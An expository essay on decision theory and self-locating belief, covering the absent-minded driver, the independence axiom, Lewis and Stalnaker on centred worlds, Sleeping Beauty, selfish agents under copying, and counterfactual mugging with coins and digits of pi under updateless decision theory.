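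Suppose he goes straight with probability 2/3 at the other junction. If he is at the first, exiting gives him 0 and going straight gives him 2 on average. If he is at the second, exiting gives him 4 and going straight gives him 1. Going straight therefore has an expected gain of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. These cancel, so he has no reason to change his plan. If *p* at the other junction were below 2/3, he would want to go straight for certain here, and if it were above 2/3, he would want to exit. Only 2/3 is an equilibrium, meaning a rule he has no reason to abandon if he expects to follow it at the other junction too.

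This shows that a probability of location can be part of a correct calculation. But the driver needs a rule before he can work out the probability, so the calculation checks a plan he already has. Dai (2009), in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, notes that in other problems several rules can pass the check even though only one is the best plan. If the driver cannot randomise, no rule passes. A driver who always goes straight thinks he is equally likely to be at either junction, so he expects 2 from exiting and 1 from going straight. A driver who always exits knows he is at the first junction, so he wants to go straight. Yet always going straight is the better plan. Dai asks why the driver shouldn't just remember that plan, or work it out again, and follow it.

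The check can also reject good plans. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board dropped the assumption that decision points divide into separate groups the driver can tell apart, and found a variant in which even the best plan fails the check. Piccione and Rubinstein accepted varying only the present choice as a plausible assumption, but not as the only reasonable one. They asked why a driver should think that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances.

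Vladimir Slepnev devised a version with higher stakes. Every day for ten days, someone chooses between a red envelope and a blue one, then forgets the choice. Each day, one of the envelopes contains $1,000. On the first day, the money is in the red envelope with probability 60%. On every later day, it is in whichever envelope the person did not pick on the first day. Always picking red earns $600 on average. Picking red with probability 91/180, just over one half, earns about $5,000. The person cannot first estimate the chance that the red envelope contains the money and then decide, because that chance depends on how they decide.

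### Whether only indexical uncertainty causes the problem

Dai at first blamed the failure of independence on indexical uncertainty in particular, because both copies exist, while only one possible world is actual. Nesov replied that independence can fail under any kind of uncertainty, because possible worlds can also affect one another when someone in one works out what would happen in another. Copies can affect each other through ordinary physics as well, but possible worlds need this kind of reasoning. On this view, independence is an approximation that works well enough as long as people are not very good at working out what would happen in other possible worlds.

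A clinic could reproduce Dai's case with a physical coin and a single patient. It tosses the coin, tells the patient the result and lets him choose a vaccine. It also examines how he makes decisions to work out what he would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and gives him a dose of that vaccine too. A patient who always chooses A gets two doses of A and has a 0.5 chance of protection. One who chooses A on heads and B on tails gets both vaccines however the coin lands, so he is certain to be protected. After heads, the value of choosing A therefore depends on what the patient would have done after tails. No real clinic could predict a person this well, but Nesov pointed out that such prediction is easy if the participants are short computer programs, because others can prove what such a program would do.

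So Nesov was right that an agent cannot always value its choices one possibility at a time, even when its uncertainty is empirical. In the clinic example, however, we can still value outcomes that way. Once we know which doses the patient received, we can give the result a utility without asking what happened in the world where the coin landed the other way. For possible worlds to interact as Dai's copies do, the patient would have to want protection in at least one of the two worlds, and be content to die in this one so long as he would have lived in the other. A utility function defined jointly over several worlds could express that wish, but few people have such a wish, whereas it is quite ordinary to want at least one of two copies to live when both exist.

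Dai took Nesov's idea further, suggesting that if agents in different possible worlds can predict one another, perhaps all sufficiently intelligent agents should bargain and adopt a single compromise set of preferences, which need not maximise expected utility. This claim goes well beyond what the clinic example supports. The agents would have to identify one another without any contact and agree on which of many possible compromises to adopt.

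### The 2026 debate

Debate about the independence axiom revived in 2026, when Ihor Kendiukhov's *On The Independence Axiom* compared it to Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians tried for centuries to prove that postulate before they found consistent geometries without it. The main argument for the independence axiom is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone prefers gamble B to gamble A before a coin toss, because of what they would get on tails, but prefers A once the coin has landed heads. A trader can charge them to switch from A to B before the toss, then charge them again to switch back if it lands heads.

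Kendiukhov replied that this argument needs two assumptions, which the economist Peter Hammond had identified in 1988: people carry out their plans, and they judge each choice only by what is still possible. The second assumption doesn't hold for a *resolute* chooser, in the philosopher Edward McClennen's sense, who picks the best overall plan and sticks to it. The trader therefore never gets to make the second sale to a resolute chooser. The driver who keeps to 2/3 also chooses resolutely.

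Johan Gustafsson defends the axioms of expected utility in *Money-Pump Arguments* and rejects this escape. When the time comes to carry out the plan, a resolute person either acts against their present preferences or has changed them to fit, and so no longer has the preferences they set out to defend. Kendiukhov conceded that this dilemma was powerful. It is much weaker against the driver, who wants the same things throughout and only refuses to trust a bad calculation, and it doesn't apply to Dai's copies, who make one choice each and have no earlier plan to abandon.

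Another reader objected that an updateless agent doesn't violate independence, because its preferences among whole policies can still obey the axiom. Kendiukhov accepted this, and suspected that one can always find some level of description at which independence holds. The axiom might then rule nothing out, because a defender can explain any apparent violation by adding the person's disappointment, or the history of the gamble, to the description of the outcome. But in the vaccine case the added detail is what the other person received, an ordinary fact that the agent cared about from the start. Independence still holds there as a useful rule about complete results for both people, and fails only as a rule about one person's dose.

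Dai also joined the discussion and recalled that the 2009 exchange with Nesov had led two months later to the first write-up of updateless decision theory. That theory allowed preferences that break independence when the uncertainty is indexical or empirical, but it still used expected utility for logical uncertainty, with a note to treat this as "a temporary placeholder until that problem is solved". As far as Dai knew in 2026, nobody had solved it.

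## Two gods and a sleeper who do not know where they are

Dai's two copies could choose the right button without knowing which of them was the original, because both wanted the same overall result. Someone who only wants a vaccine for themselves can't so easily ignore which one they are. The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker disagree about what such a person doesn't know. Lewis thinks they could know every fact about the world and still not know their own place in it, while Stalnaker thinks anyone who doesn't know where they are must also be missing some fact about the world.

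### Ignorance that remains when the facts run out

John Perry imagined an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, lost in Stanford's library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. Perry held that however much Lingens reads, he won't know who or where he is until he is ready to say "I am Rudolf Lingens" and "This place is aisle five, floor six, of Main Library, Stanford".

Like the shopper, a real amnesiac would probably know some description that fits nobody else, such as "the only bearded man in a plaid shirt reading a biography of Lingens". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his ignorance is purely indexical only if he thinks another such reader might exist somewhere.

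The uncertainty in Lewis's example is purely indexical from the start. Two gods inhabit a world and know exactly which world it is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. Lewis argued that if they found out, they would know more than before but would learn no new facts about the world, because they already knew them all. He acknowledged that the case was strange, since people can usually tell whose eyes they are looking through. He suggested that the gods might see every part of their world equally well, so neither could tell from his view which god he was.

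### Belief as locating oneself

Lewis proposed that to believe anything is to ascribe a property to oneself. He concluded that this should replace the usual account, on which to believe something is to rule out some possible worlds. A god who learned that he lives on the tallest mountain would ascribe to himself the property of living there. Someone who believes that London has eight million inhabitants ascribes to themselves the property of living in a world where it does.

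All ignorance then becomes ignorance of where one is. Empirical ignorance, for example, is ignorance of which world one is in. Lewis could therefore use centred worlds throughout decision theory. A single weighting can even cover both the laws of nature and the agent's location.

Schwarz argues in *The tyranny of the objective* that all ordinary belief starts from a perspective. Someone looking out of a window learns that it is raining here and now. They can infer that it rains at some place and time in the history of the world, but this is an unusual thing to believe, and they believe it only because of the first belief. This seems right about how people learn, and it fits how they act, since they fetch an umbrella because they believe it is raining here and now.

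### A second world with the gods exchanged

Stalnaker's unification goes in the opposite direction, treating uncertainty about where one is as uncertainty about which world is actual. Let's call the god on the tallest mountain Alf and the other Bert. For Stalnaker, there is another possible world exactly like theirs except that Alf and Bert have switched places. When Alf wonders whether he is on the tallest mountain, he is wondering which of these two worlds is actual. So he does not know every fact about his world, and Lewis was wrong to suppose that he could while still not knowing where he is.

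This works only if two worlds can differ solely in who is who. Philosophers call such bare facts about identity *haecceities*, from the Latin for "thisness", and Stalnaker concedes that his approach needs them. Someone who thinks a world is only its pattern of features will reply that swapping Alf and Bert gives two descriptions of the same world.

Stalnaker's account can explain most cases of being lost without haecceities, or bare identities. Milano (2018), in *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, describes a sailor, Tom, who has a detailed digital map of the region but no working GPS after a storm. Tom doesn't know where he is, but he also doesn't know where a certain damaged ship is, which is an ordinary fact about the world, so the account explains his uncertainty easily. It needs haecceities only for cases like the gods, or for copies who know every impersonal fact about themselves.

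Milano nevertheless prefers Lewis's account, arguing that only it allows for both directions in which people reason. A "cartographer" uses knowledge of their own position to work out what the world is like, and a "pathfinder" uses knowledge of the world to work out their own position.

### Whether "I" is just another name

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever doubt that there is anything special here to explain. In their 2013 version of Perry's supermarket story, a shopper follows a trail of sugar looking for Clark Kent and keeps passing Superman. Realising that Superman is Clark Kent changes the shopper's behaviour, just as Perry's discovery changed his, but it has nothing to do with "I". Gottlob Frege made such puzzles famous. Someone can know that Hesperus, the evening star, is a planet without knowing that Phosphorus, the morning star, is one, although both are Venus. The god who knows that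 the god on the tallest mountain throws manna, but not that he himself does, may be in the same position.

Magidor likewise calls the special status of self-locating attitudes a "myth", and argues in particular against Lewis's move from possible worlds to centred worlds.

Cappelen and Dever also offer a way to explain action without "I". Suppose Mike's trousers catch fire while his friend Andy is watching. Both believe that Mike's trousers are on fire, and both want Mike to drop to the ground and roll. Mike rolls and Andy doesn't, because only Mike is able to make Mike roll. This explanation works for the fire but not for a Perry who has forgotten his name. He wants John Perry to stop and is able to make John Perry stop, yet he goes on looking for somebody else. Cappelen and Dever can call this another Frege puzzle, but then they can't explain his behavior by ability alone.

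Stokke distinguishes the claim that people need self-locating thoughts to act intentionally from the claim that such thoughts require a new theory of attitudes. In *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, Ninan defends the second claim but admits that the shopper, the amnesiac and probably the gods are Frege puzzles. Ninan argues that philosophers use the content of an attitude both to explain what people do and to identify what they agree about, and that no single content can serve both purposes when the attitude is self-locating.

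When two passengers each want the last seat on a train, both think "I want to sit there" and lunge for it, so to explain their behaviour we should say that they want the same thing. But each prefers a different outcome, so we should also say that they want different things. The name "Superman" creates no such conflict, because two people who both want Superman to clean up the sugar will act alike and prefer the same outcome. This contrast is a better argument than the example of the gods for treating "I" as special, and it applies directly to preferences.

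### Sleeping Beauty without "I" or "now"

Even if self-locating thoughts are special, we might not need them to work out probabilities. The usual test is a problem the philosopher Adam Elga made famous in 2000. On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty goes to sleep, and on Monday experimenters wake her. If a fair coin lands heads, she sleeps through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they give her a drug that makes her forget Monday's waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. What probability should she then give to heads?

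Lewis answered 1/2, because Beauty gave heads that probability on Sunday and has learned nothing since, as she knew she would wake up however the coin landed. Elga answered 1/3, because over many repetitions of the experiment only a third of her wakings would follow heads.

Lewis's answer leads to trouble if someone tells Beauty that it is Monday. After heads she wakes only on Monday, but after tails only half her wakings are on Monday, so by the usual rule for updating, her probability for heads should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. But the experimenters could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, so Beauty could be 2/3 confident that a fair coin they haven't tossed yet will land heads. Nick Bostrom suggested that she should say 1/2 both before and after she learns the day. The post *sleeping beauty should remain pure* objects that, on this view, if tails led to a million wakings, learning that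 this was the first would rule out 99.9999% of the situations Beauty could be in after tails without changing her confidence in tails.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, reaches 1/3 without using "I" or "now". Under *full non-indexical conditioning*, Beauty's evidence is that somebody, at some time, has exactly her memories and experiences, in every detail. No two wakings are quite alike, since a fly might crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. Any particular set of experiences is very unlikely at a given waking, but tails gives it two chances to occur and heads only one. Beauty's experiences are therefore about twice as likely to occur after tails, so heads has a probability of about 1/3.

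We can do the calculation exactly if Beauty's wakings differ only in a string of *n* random bits, each 0 or 1, which she sees after waking. Any given string has a probability of *p* = 2^−*n* of appearing at a given waking. After heads, the chance that it appears is *p*. After tails, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*². So once she has seen the string,

$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{\tfrac12 p}{\tfrac12 p+\tfrac12(2p-p^2)}=\frac{1}{3-p}=\frac{1}{3-2^{-n}}.$$

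| Random bits seen | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.364 |
| 5 | 0.337 |
| 10 | 0.333 |

These figures assume that the two days' bits are independent. If the experimenters always showed her the same bits on Tuesday as on Monday, the answer would stay at 1/2 however many she saw. If they showed her a single bit and always switched it on Tuesday, the answer would be exactly 1/3.

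Neal supports 1/3 with two cases that avoid Beauty's odd situation. In one, a Prince sleeps in the same room, and the experimenters wake him on both days however the coin lands, erasing his memory of Monday. If he wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too, he should give heads a probability of 1/3, because he was certain to see her awake after tails but had only a 1/2 chance of it after heads. Beauty has the same information as the Prince and can talk to him, so she seems to have no reason to disagree.

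The other case involves no memory loss. A sailor visits a woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he has a child with each woman. If it lands heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*. You are his child, and you don't know which city the book lists first. Your mother had a 1/2 chance of having his child after heads and was certain to have one after tails, so the probability that you are his only child is 1/3. If you later find that your city comes first, that probability rises to 1/2, just as Beauty's probability of heads does when she learns that it is Monday.

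### Disputes over the method

The calculation with random bits also conflicts with the *reflection principle*, which requires your present probability to equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have later. Before Beauty has seen any bits, she gives heads a probability of 1/2, but she knows that after the next bit she will give it 0.4, whether the bit is a 0 or a 1. The principle therefore requires her to give heads 0.4 now.

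The post *Anthropics* extends the objection to a universe that contains either one copy of you or a large number *N* of copies, with equal probability. Before the copies see any random bits, the method gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. After each copy has seen a long independent string of bits, the method gives odds of about *N* to 1 in favour of the larger number, a shift every copy could have predicted. If the copies then forget all but the last bit, the odds fall to about 2 to 1.

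According to a reply in *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2*, Beauty can identify today without using "now" only by what she experiences. The less likely two wakings are to share those experiences, the more likely the experiences are to pick out a single day. This explains why a meaningless bit can matter to the calculation, but it doesn't make it any less odd to expect to change one's mind in a known direction.

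Neal would avoid the problem by denying that a person's wakings could match exactly, and he warns against drawing conclusions from fantastic assumptions. That is a fair answer for humans, but a computer program can receive exactly the same input twice, so the jump from 0.5 to 0.4 could happen to it.

Those who answer 1/2 have a similar difficulty. Some of them follow the Halfer Rule, under which Beauty updates her impersonal beliefs only on the impersonal part of her evidence. Conitzer (2016), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, argues that the rule can require beliefs that nobody could reasonably hold, because they violate the reflection principle so badly. Suppose Beauty wakes on both days and sees one of two coins on Monday and the other on Tuesday, without remembering the first. If she sees heads, her impersonal evidence is that at least one coin landed heads, so her probability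 that the coins match falls from 1/2 to 1/3. It also falls to 1/3 if she sees tails, so she could have predicted the change on Sunday, which violates the reflection principle.

Neal's method gives the same bad answer if she sees only the coin. But if she also notices the fly and everything else, the answer returns to about 1/2, because two heads give two chances for someone to have exactly these experiences while looking at heads. The method therefore works well only when experience is rich in detail.

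Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, instead treats the Sleeping Beauty problem as one about coping with lost information, because if the coin lands tails, Beauty can't keep what she learned on Monday. Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, takes a middle position, in which facts about one's own location never count directly for or against a physical theory, but determine how much weight to give different provisional estimates of its probability.

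Beauty may not need to settle any of this to act. Suppose that at each waking she can take a bet that wins $2 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if it landed heads. If she always accepts, she wins $4 after tails and loses $3 after heads, an average gain of $0.50. If the experimenters settle only one bet however many times she accepts, she wins $2 or loses $3, an average loss of $0.50. She can work out on Sunday that she should take the bet under the first arrangement and refuse it under the second, and she can follow that plan whether she thinks heads has a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes. Armstrong argues more generally that a few principles settle the variants of the problem once we fully specify the decision.

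### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Neal says readers may replace the coin with a question whose answer nobody involved knows, such as whether the 1,341,735th digit of pi is even or odd. His calculation doesn't change. Beauty starts by giving each answer a probability of 1/2, and her experiences are about twice as likely under the answer that leads to two wakings.

One argument against this starts from the many-worlds interpretation. If a quantum event decides the toss, all three wakings exist in one branch or another, and Beauty can reasonably wonder which one she is in. With a digit of pi, only one outcome is possible, so she can't count herself among wakings that contradict mathematics. She will wake up whatever the digit is, and waking up can't change it. On this argument, she should answer 1/3 for the quantum coin and 1/2 for the digit.

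But this would also rule out 1/3 for an ordinary coin in a single history, since the waking after heads and the wakings after tails never exist together there either. And evidence doesn't have to affect what it is evidence for. The Prince can't change a digit of pi by seeing that Beauty is awake, but he was more likely to see her awake if the digit leads to two wakings. If he may revise his opinion of an unknown digit based on what he sees, Beauty may too. So there is no good reason for the type of coin to change her answer.

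The conclusion can look absurd in extreme cases. Suppose one answer leads to one waking and the other to a million. When Beauty wakes, she should be almost certain of a mathematical fact she has not tried to work out. If a calculator that is wrong once in a thousand times then gives the answer that leads to one waking, she should still bet on the other answer at about 1,000 to 1. But the same odds would apply if the experimenters tossed a coin and she read the result in a report that was wrong equally often, so people who find this absurd have a reason to doubt the method for coins as well as for digits. Neal discusses a similar worry about a "presumptuous philosopher", who is so confident that the universe contains many intelligent species that virtually no experiment could change his mind.

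### What "I get the $100" requires

Suppose there is $100 on top of the tallest mountain, and whichever god lives there may keep it. An impartial utility function, which counts a benefit to either god equally, assigns this world a single number. An impartial god knows which world he is in, so he has no uncertainty about its utility.

A selfish god wants to give the world a utility of 100 if he is on the tallest mountain and 0 if he is on the coldest. Possible worlds are too coarse for this, as they were for Ann and Bob, because there is only one world and it can have only one utility. That world corresponds to two centred worlds, one with each god at its centre, and each can have its own utility.

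Stalnaker could avoid centred worlds by giving Alf a preference for worlds in which Alf gets the money. That works if two worlds can differ in nothing but who is who, but it means that selfish people with identical thoughts have different utility functions, since Alf's favours Alf and Bert's favours Bert. With centred worlds, both have the same function, "the one at the centre gets the money". The passengers who want the last seat can be described in either way, and the predicted behaviour is the same.

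The choice of description also affects whether preferences change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that decision theorists usually assume that utilities stay constant, but that this assumption may need revising if people care about when things happen to them. Someone who always wants to do the washing-up tomorrow has the same centred preference every day, but on Monday they want to do it on Tuesday, and on Tuesday they want to do it on Wednesday. So they disagree with their earlier self about which day to do it, even without copying or memory loss.

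### Copying a selfish agent

Copying makes the disagreement sharper. In a comment on his post *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai imagines an egoist who is about to be copied. Afterwards, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy.

Before the copying, the egoist expects to become either copy with equal probability. It expects half a unit if the chooser takes the single unit, and one unit if the chooser gives the other copy two, so it wants the chooser to be generous. After the copying, though, the chooser gets nothing by being generous, so it takes the single unit. Beforehand, the egoist would have given up anything less than half a unit of pleasure to prevent this.

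| Who is judging | One unit for the chooser | Two units for the other copy |
|---|---|---|
| The egoist before copying | 0.5 | 1 |
| The chooser after copying | 1 | 0 |
| Someone who adds up both copies' pleasure | 1 | 2 |

As with the prize for the green-haired copy, we could say that the egoist kept the same values and learned which copy it was. But ordinary learning doesn't have this effect. A cook who plans to throw an egg away if it smells bad will still want to do so after smelling it. What the cook does with a bad egg doesn't affect what would have happened with a good one. The chooser's decision, however, determines what the other copy gets, and before the copying the egoist had to count that copy as someone it might become. The same kind of interaction between copies violated the axiom of independence in the vaccine example.

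Dai's post describes three ways to build a selfish artificial agent. The first is to make its utility depend on its own perceptions. The second is to give it a fixed utility function over worlds that includes a detailed description of the agent. The third is to have it start out caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stop caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

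Agents of the first and third kinds will want to change themselves before copying, for the same reason the egoist did. An agent of the second kind won't, because its values stay fixed. If its description fits both copies equally well, it will favour giving the two units before and after copying. But Dai doubts that people could be agents of the second kind, since nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain.

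One of Dai's readers replied that people don't need a description if they have something that points to themselves. A computer can store the position of a piece of data on its own disk without describing the data, and the stored position still works if someone moves the whole computer. This is a good explanation of how a newborn could be selfish, but it doesn't help with copying. If someone copies the computer and the two machines later store different data, the same stored position leads to different data on each.

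If selfish values do shift in this way, a person who notices it has to decide how to respond. An agent of the third kind would freeze its current values. Dai points out that a human might instead regard the earlier shifts as mistakes and try to undo them. But someone who undid every shift, back to before their first observation, would no longer be selfish. Either response would keep the person's values fixed from then on, so consistency is no reason to prefer one over the other. Dai doesn't choose between them, and also leaves open that people might reasonably keep their inconsistent way of deciding because they value it for its own sake.

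## A bet offered after the coin has landed, with a physical coin and with a digit of pi

Dai's egoist turned against its own earlier wishes once it learned which copy it was. A single person who learns how a coin landed can end up in the same position. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov imagined Omega, an honest predictor who tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after heads. You first hear of the game when Omega tells you that the coin landed heads and asks for the money. (Nesov has Omega ask after tails, but others use heads, as here.)

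Paying seems pointless, because the coin has landed and Omega will never come back. Before the toss, a commitment to pay would have been worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing. Nesov asks whether you should pay without such a contract. He also assumes that the coin lands the same way in nearly every branch of many-worlds, so you can't justify paying by pointing to other versions of you who get the $10,000, since there are almost none.

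One reader compared this to a neighbour who buys a lottery ticket for you while you are out. Only two tickets are left, at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. He picks the wrong one and asks for his $100 back. Several readers would pay him, but another noted that you have to keep living near him, which gives you a reason to pay that you don't have with Omega.

### The bet as a program

Wei Dai wrote the game as a short program in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), to illustrate a theory in which agents have a utility function over a list of possible universes. The program takes "heads" or "tails" as input, and the agent starts with $100. On heads, the program gives the agent's decision procedure the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if the agent pays. On tails, a routine predicts what the same procedure would do if given "heads", and the program adds $10,000 if the prediction is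 "pay".

| Policy after heads | Balance if heads | Balance if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing, as long as the agent keeps counting both runs after it hears "heads". If the prediction is equally accurate for payers and refusers, paying is better whenever that accuracy is above 50.5%.

We can value each balance separately, as we could with the patient whose clinic predicted his choices. The disagreement is about how much the tails run should count once the agent knows that the coin landed heads. An agent that updates gives it no weight, while an updateless agent keeps its weight at one half. That number is now a *caring weight*, meaning how much a world counts in the agent's preferences, and no longer a belief about how the coin landed.

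A reader invented a rival predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet one of the two, and *p* is the probability that it is No-mega. A policy of paying Omega earns $4,950 × (1 − *p*) on average and a policy of refusing earns $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. Awkwardly, fixed caring weights require a strictly updateless agent to use the value of *p* it started with, even when Omega is standing in front of it.

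A symmetrical version of the game seems to favour paying. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid after the other result. People who always pay gain $9,900 for certain, and people who always refuse get nothing. But someone who cares only about the actual world could also pay here, if they realise they would reason the same way after either result. In the original game, the payer benefits only in a world they know is not actual.

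### Replacing the coin with a digit

Suppose Omega uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid if it had been even. Vladimir Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) discusses a version of this bet in which the agent must settle its decision procedure before it can calculate the digit, but can calculate it by the time Omega asks.

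Slepnev imagined an AI that has to write a successor program to play the game, and that keeps whatever the program wins. The AI only has to decide whether the successor will pay, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that considers odd and even equally likely should accept, so it writes a successor that pays. The successor then calculates that the digit is even and pays anyway, although to the successor this is like paying because 2 + 2 = 4.

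If the AI wants to agree with its successors, it seems to need permanent caring weights for mathematically impossible worlds. Slepnev found this startling, but couldn't see how to avoid it if an agent bets on digits of pi the same way it bets on coins.

The digit also makes it less clear what Omega is predicting. With a coin, Omega can run your decision procedure, tell it "heads" and see what it does. But if the digit is odd, a procedure that calculates the digit itself will find that it is odd. Nesov suggested in 2009 that Omega could alter the procedure so that the calculation's result is replaced with "even". Which rule does best depends on whether Omega does this.

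| Rule | Average gain if Omega leaves the calculation alone | Average gain if Omega replaces the result with "even" |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only after calculating that the digit is odd | $5,000 | $0 |

The last rule can earn the agent money even though Omega never asks for payment when the digit is odd. If the digit is odd and Omega doesn't alter the calculation in its prediction, the predicted agent calculates "odd" and pays, so the real agent gets $10,000. If the digit is even, the agent refuses and loses nothing. Against this kind of predictor, an agent does best by acting on what it calculates.

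Altering the calculation has its own difficulties. One critic asked Nesov how Omega would handle the question of whether 1 is even, which is connected to everything else the agent knows about numbers. Nesov thought this alteration would be harder but no different in principle. Another suggestion, from the 2012 discussion, was that Omega compare the proofs of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". If the digit is odd, both statements are trivially true, so Omega would go by the one with the shorter proof. This works only if the agent's behaviour is easier to work out than the digit, which may be what makes a digit usable as a coin.

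Nesov also described a version that avoids impossible worlds. The 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and the 10,001st is 5. Omega might have picked either position. It asks for $100 in the world where it picked the first and pays $10,000 in the world where it picked the second. The choice of position then works like a coin toss, as it did for the doomsday device that picked its digit at random. The difficult case is where Omega could only have used one digit.

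### Finding one's place and revising the collection

Nesov later argued for treating that case differently, starting from the fixed collection of possible worlds across which an updateless agent judges its policies. When the agent sees the coin land heads, it learns where it is in the collection, but the collection stays the same. Nesov calls this resolving indexical uncertainty, in a broad sense like Lewis's that includes not knowing which world is actual.

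An agent learns from a calculation what the worlds in the collection are like, or which worlds belong in it. With the coin, the collection contains a heads world and a tails world, so paying is worth $4,950 both before and after the agent sees the result. The digit of pi is the same in every world, so the policy of paying is worth either −$100 or $10,000 across the collection, and $4,950 is only the agent's average of the two. When the agent calculates that the digit is even, it learns that the policy was always worth −$100.

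Nesov compares calculating Omega's digit to resolving uncertainty about one's own utility function. Suppose a machine is instructed to collect stamps if the millionth digit of pi is odd and coins if it is even. When it calculates the digit, it learns which goal it was given, but not where it is. Similarly, an agent that calculates Omega's digit learns how its own preferences rank the two policies.

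Before calculating, the agent can foresee how it would judge the policy after either answer. Nesov did not know how the agent should weigh these future judgements against its present one, but he leaned towards not paying in this puzzle.

His argument assumes that the collection contains no impossible worlds. If the agent includes both worlds where the digit is even and worlds where it is odd, it learns only which kind of world it is in when it calculates the digit, and it should pay. One participant in the 2012 discussion thought it was a mistake to have caring weights for mathematical statements, because an agent should care about what the statements describe. Most people would probably agree that they have less reason to give up $100 for a version of themselves who could not have existed than for one who might have. But this is a judgement about what to value, and someone who cares equally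 about both can consistently pay.

Some empirical uncertainty also behaves like logical uncertainty. If an unmeasured constant of nature has the same value in every world in the collection, measuring it changes the agent's estimate of a policy's value across the whole collection, just as calculating a digit does. Nesov accepted that logical uncertainty resembles ignorance of such a constant, and that how an observation counts depends on which worlds the agent started with.

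### Whether calculating is just another way of looking

Another participant asked how calculating a digit differs from waiting for a coin to land, if probability only measures what someone knows. The reply was that nobody can consistently be certain of the axioms of mathematics and 50% sure of a digit that follows from them. But this is inconsistent only for a logically omniscient agent. Someone who hasn't calculated a digit is in a similar position to an early physicist, who could reasonably believe Newton's laws without having made the observations that would refute them.

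Another example combines empirical and logical uncertainty. Someone wants to know what is in a safe and can work out the combination by solving a mathematical problem. Until they solve it, not knowing the contents feels just like not knowing the answer. This similarity is a good reason to use probabilities for both. It is a weaker reason to think the agent should care about both sets of alternatives, because the safe could have held something else, while the answer to the problem could not have been different.

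Slepnev's argument about the successor better supports treating the bets alike, because it concerns what the agent wants before it calculates. If the agent would write a successor that pays, it has to explain why it should refuse when it plays the game itself. Nesov would answer that the agent has since learned what its own preferences recommend. The agent that wrote the successor could reply that it had allowed for both possibilities and still preferred to pay.

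### Commitments based on bad mathematics

Cole Wyeth objects in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that an agent using updateless decision theory (UDT), if it is updateless about logic, could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. For example, suppose a faulty shortcut convinces an agent that a certain digit of pi is 90% likely to be odd. It adopts a policy of accepting a bet that wins $1,000 if the digit is odd and loses $5,000 if it is even, for an expected gain of $400. It later finds the error and calculates that the digit is even, but if it is strictly updateless, it still pays the $5,000.

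*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes the same problem for agents that use logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with more computation. The early probabilities can be almost anything, so there is little reason to trust commitments based on them. If the agent thinks longer before it commits, it may learn the fact it would have wanted to bet on.

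Demski and colleagues suggest that an agent should update when the predictor does. In their version of Omega's game, the coin is biased by an unknown amount, and Omega shows you some practice tosses first. A policy of paying loses $10 on heads and gains $100 on tails. If Omega predicts what you would do after seeing those same tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega's payment depends on how likely you are to pay across all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay whatever they show. Demski and colleagues want agents to treat calculations the same way, but have not found a satisfactory method. One obstacle is that an agent's beliefs can change as it thinks, without any single event that counts as an observation.

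Martín Soto argued in 2024 that agents face an unavoidable trade-off in learning the digit. Knowing it helps with any decision that depends on it, but an agent that acts on what it learns can no longer cooperate with the version of itself that would have found the opposite. The same trade-off arises in conflicts where each side wants the other to back down and both do worst if neither does. If one side waits to see what its rival does, the rival can commit to being aggressive, and the side that waited then does best to give way. So each side has a reason to commit first, before thinking very much, and both may commit to a fight.

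Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents never need to avoid information, as long as they respond to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the earlier self still has to decide which information should affect its later actions. Agents that start with different beliefs will decide this differently, and he saw no good reason to expect their policies to be compatible. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't help an agent whose earlier self was badly mistaken about mathematics.

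### Learning from calculation only

One compromise is to update on calculations but not on observations. The agent then pays Omega when a coin lands heads and never has a reason to avoid thinking, but it refuses the bet on the digit of pi. A supporter of this view in the 2024 debate was willing to accept that loss because such bets are probably rare and an agent that expected one could build another agent that would pay. Soto answered that the agent would have to make such commitments early, when it might still choose badly.

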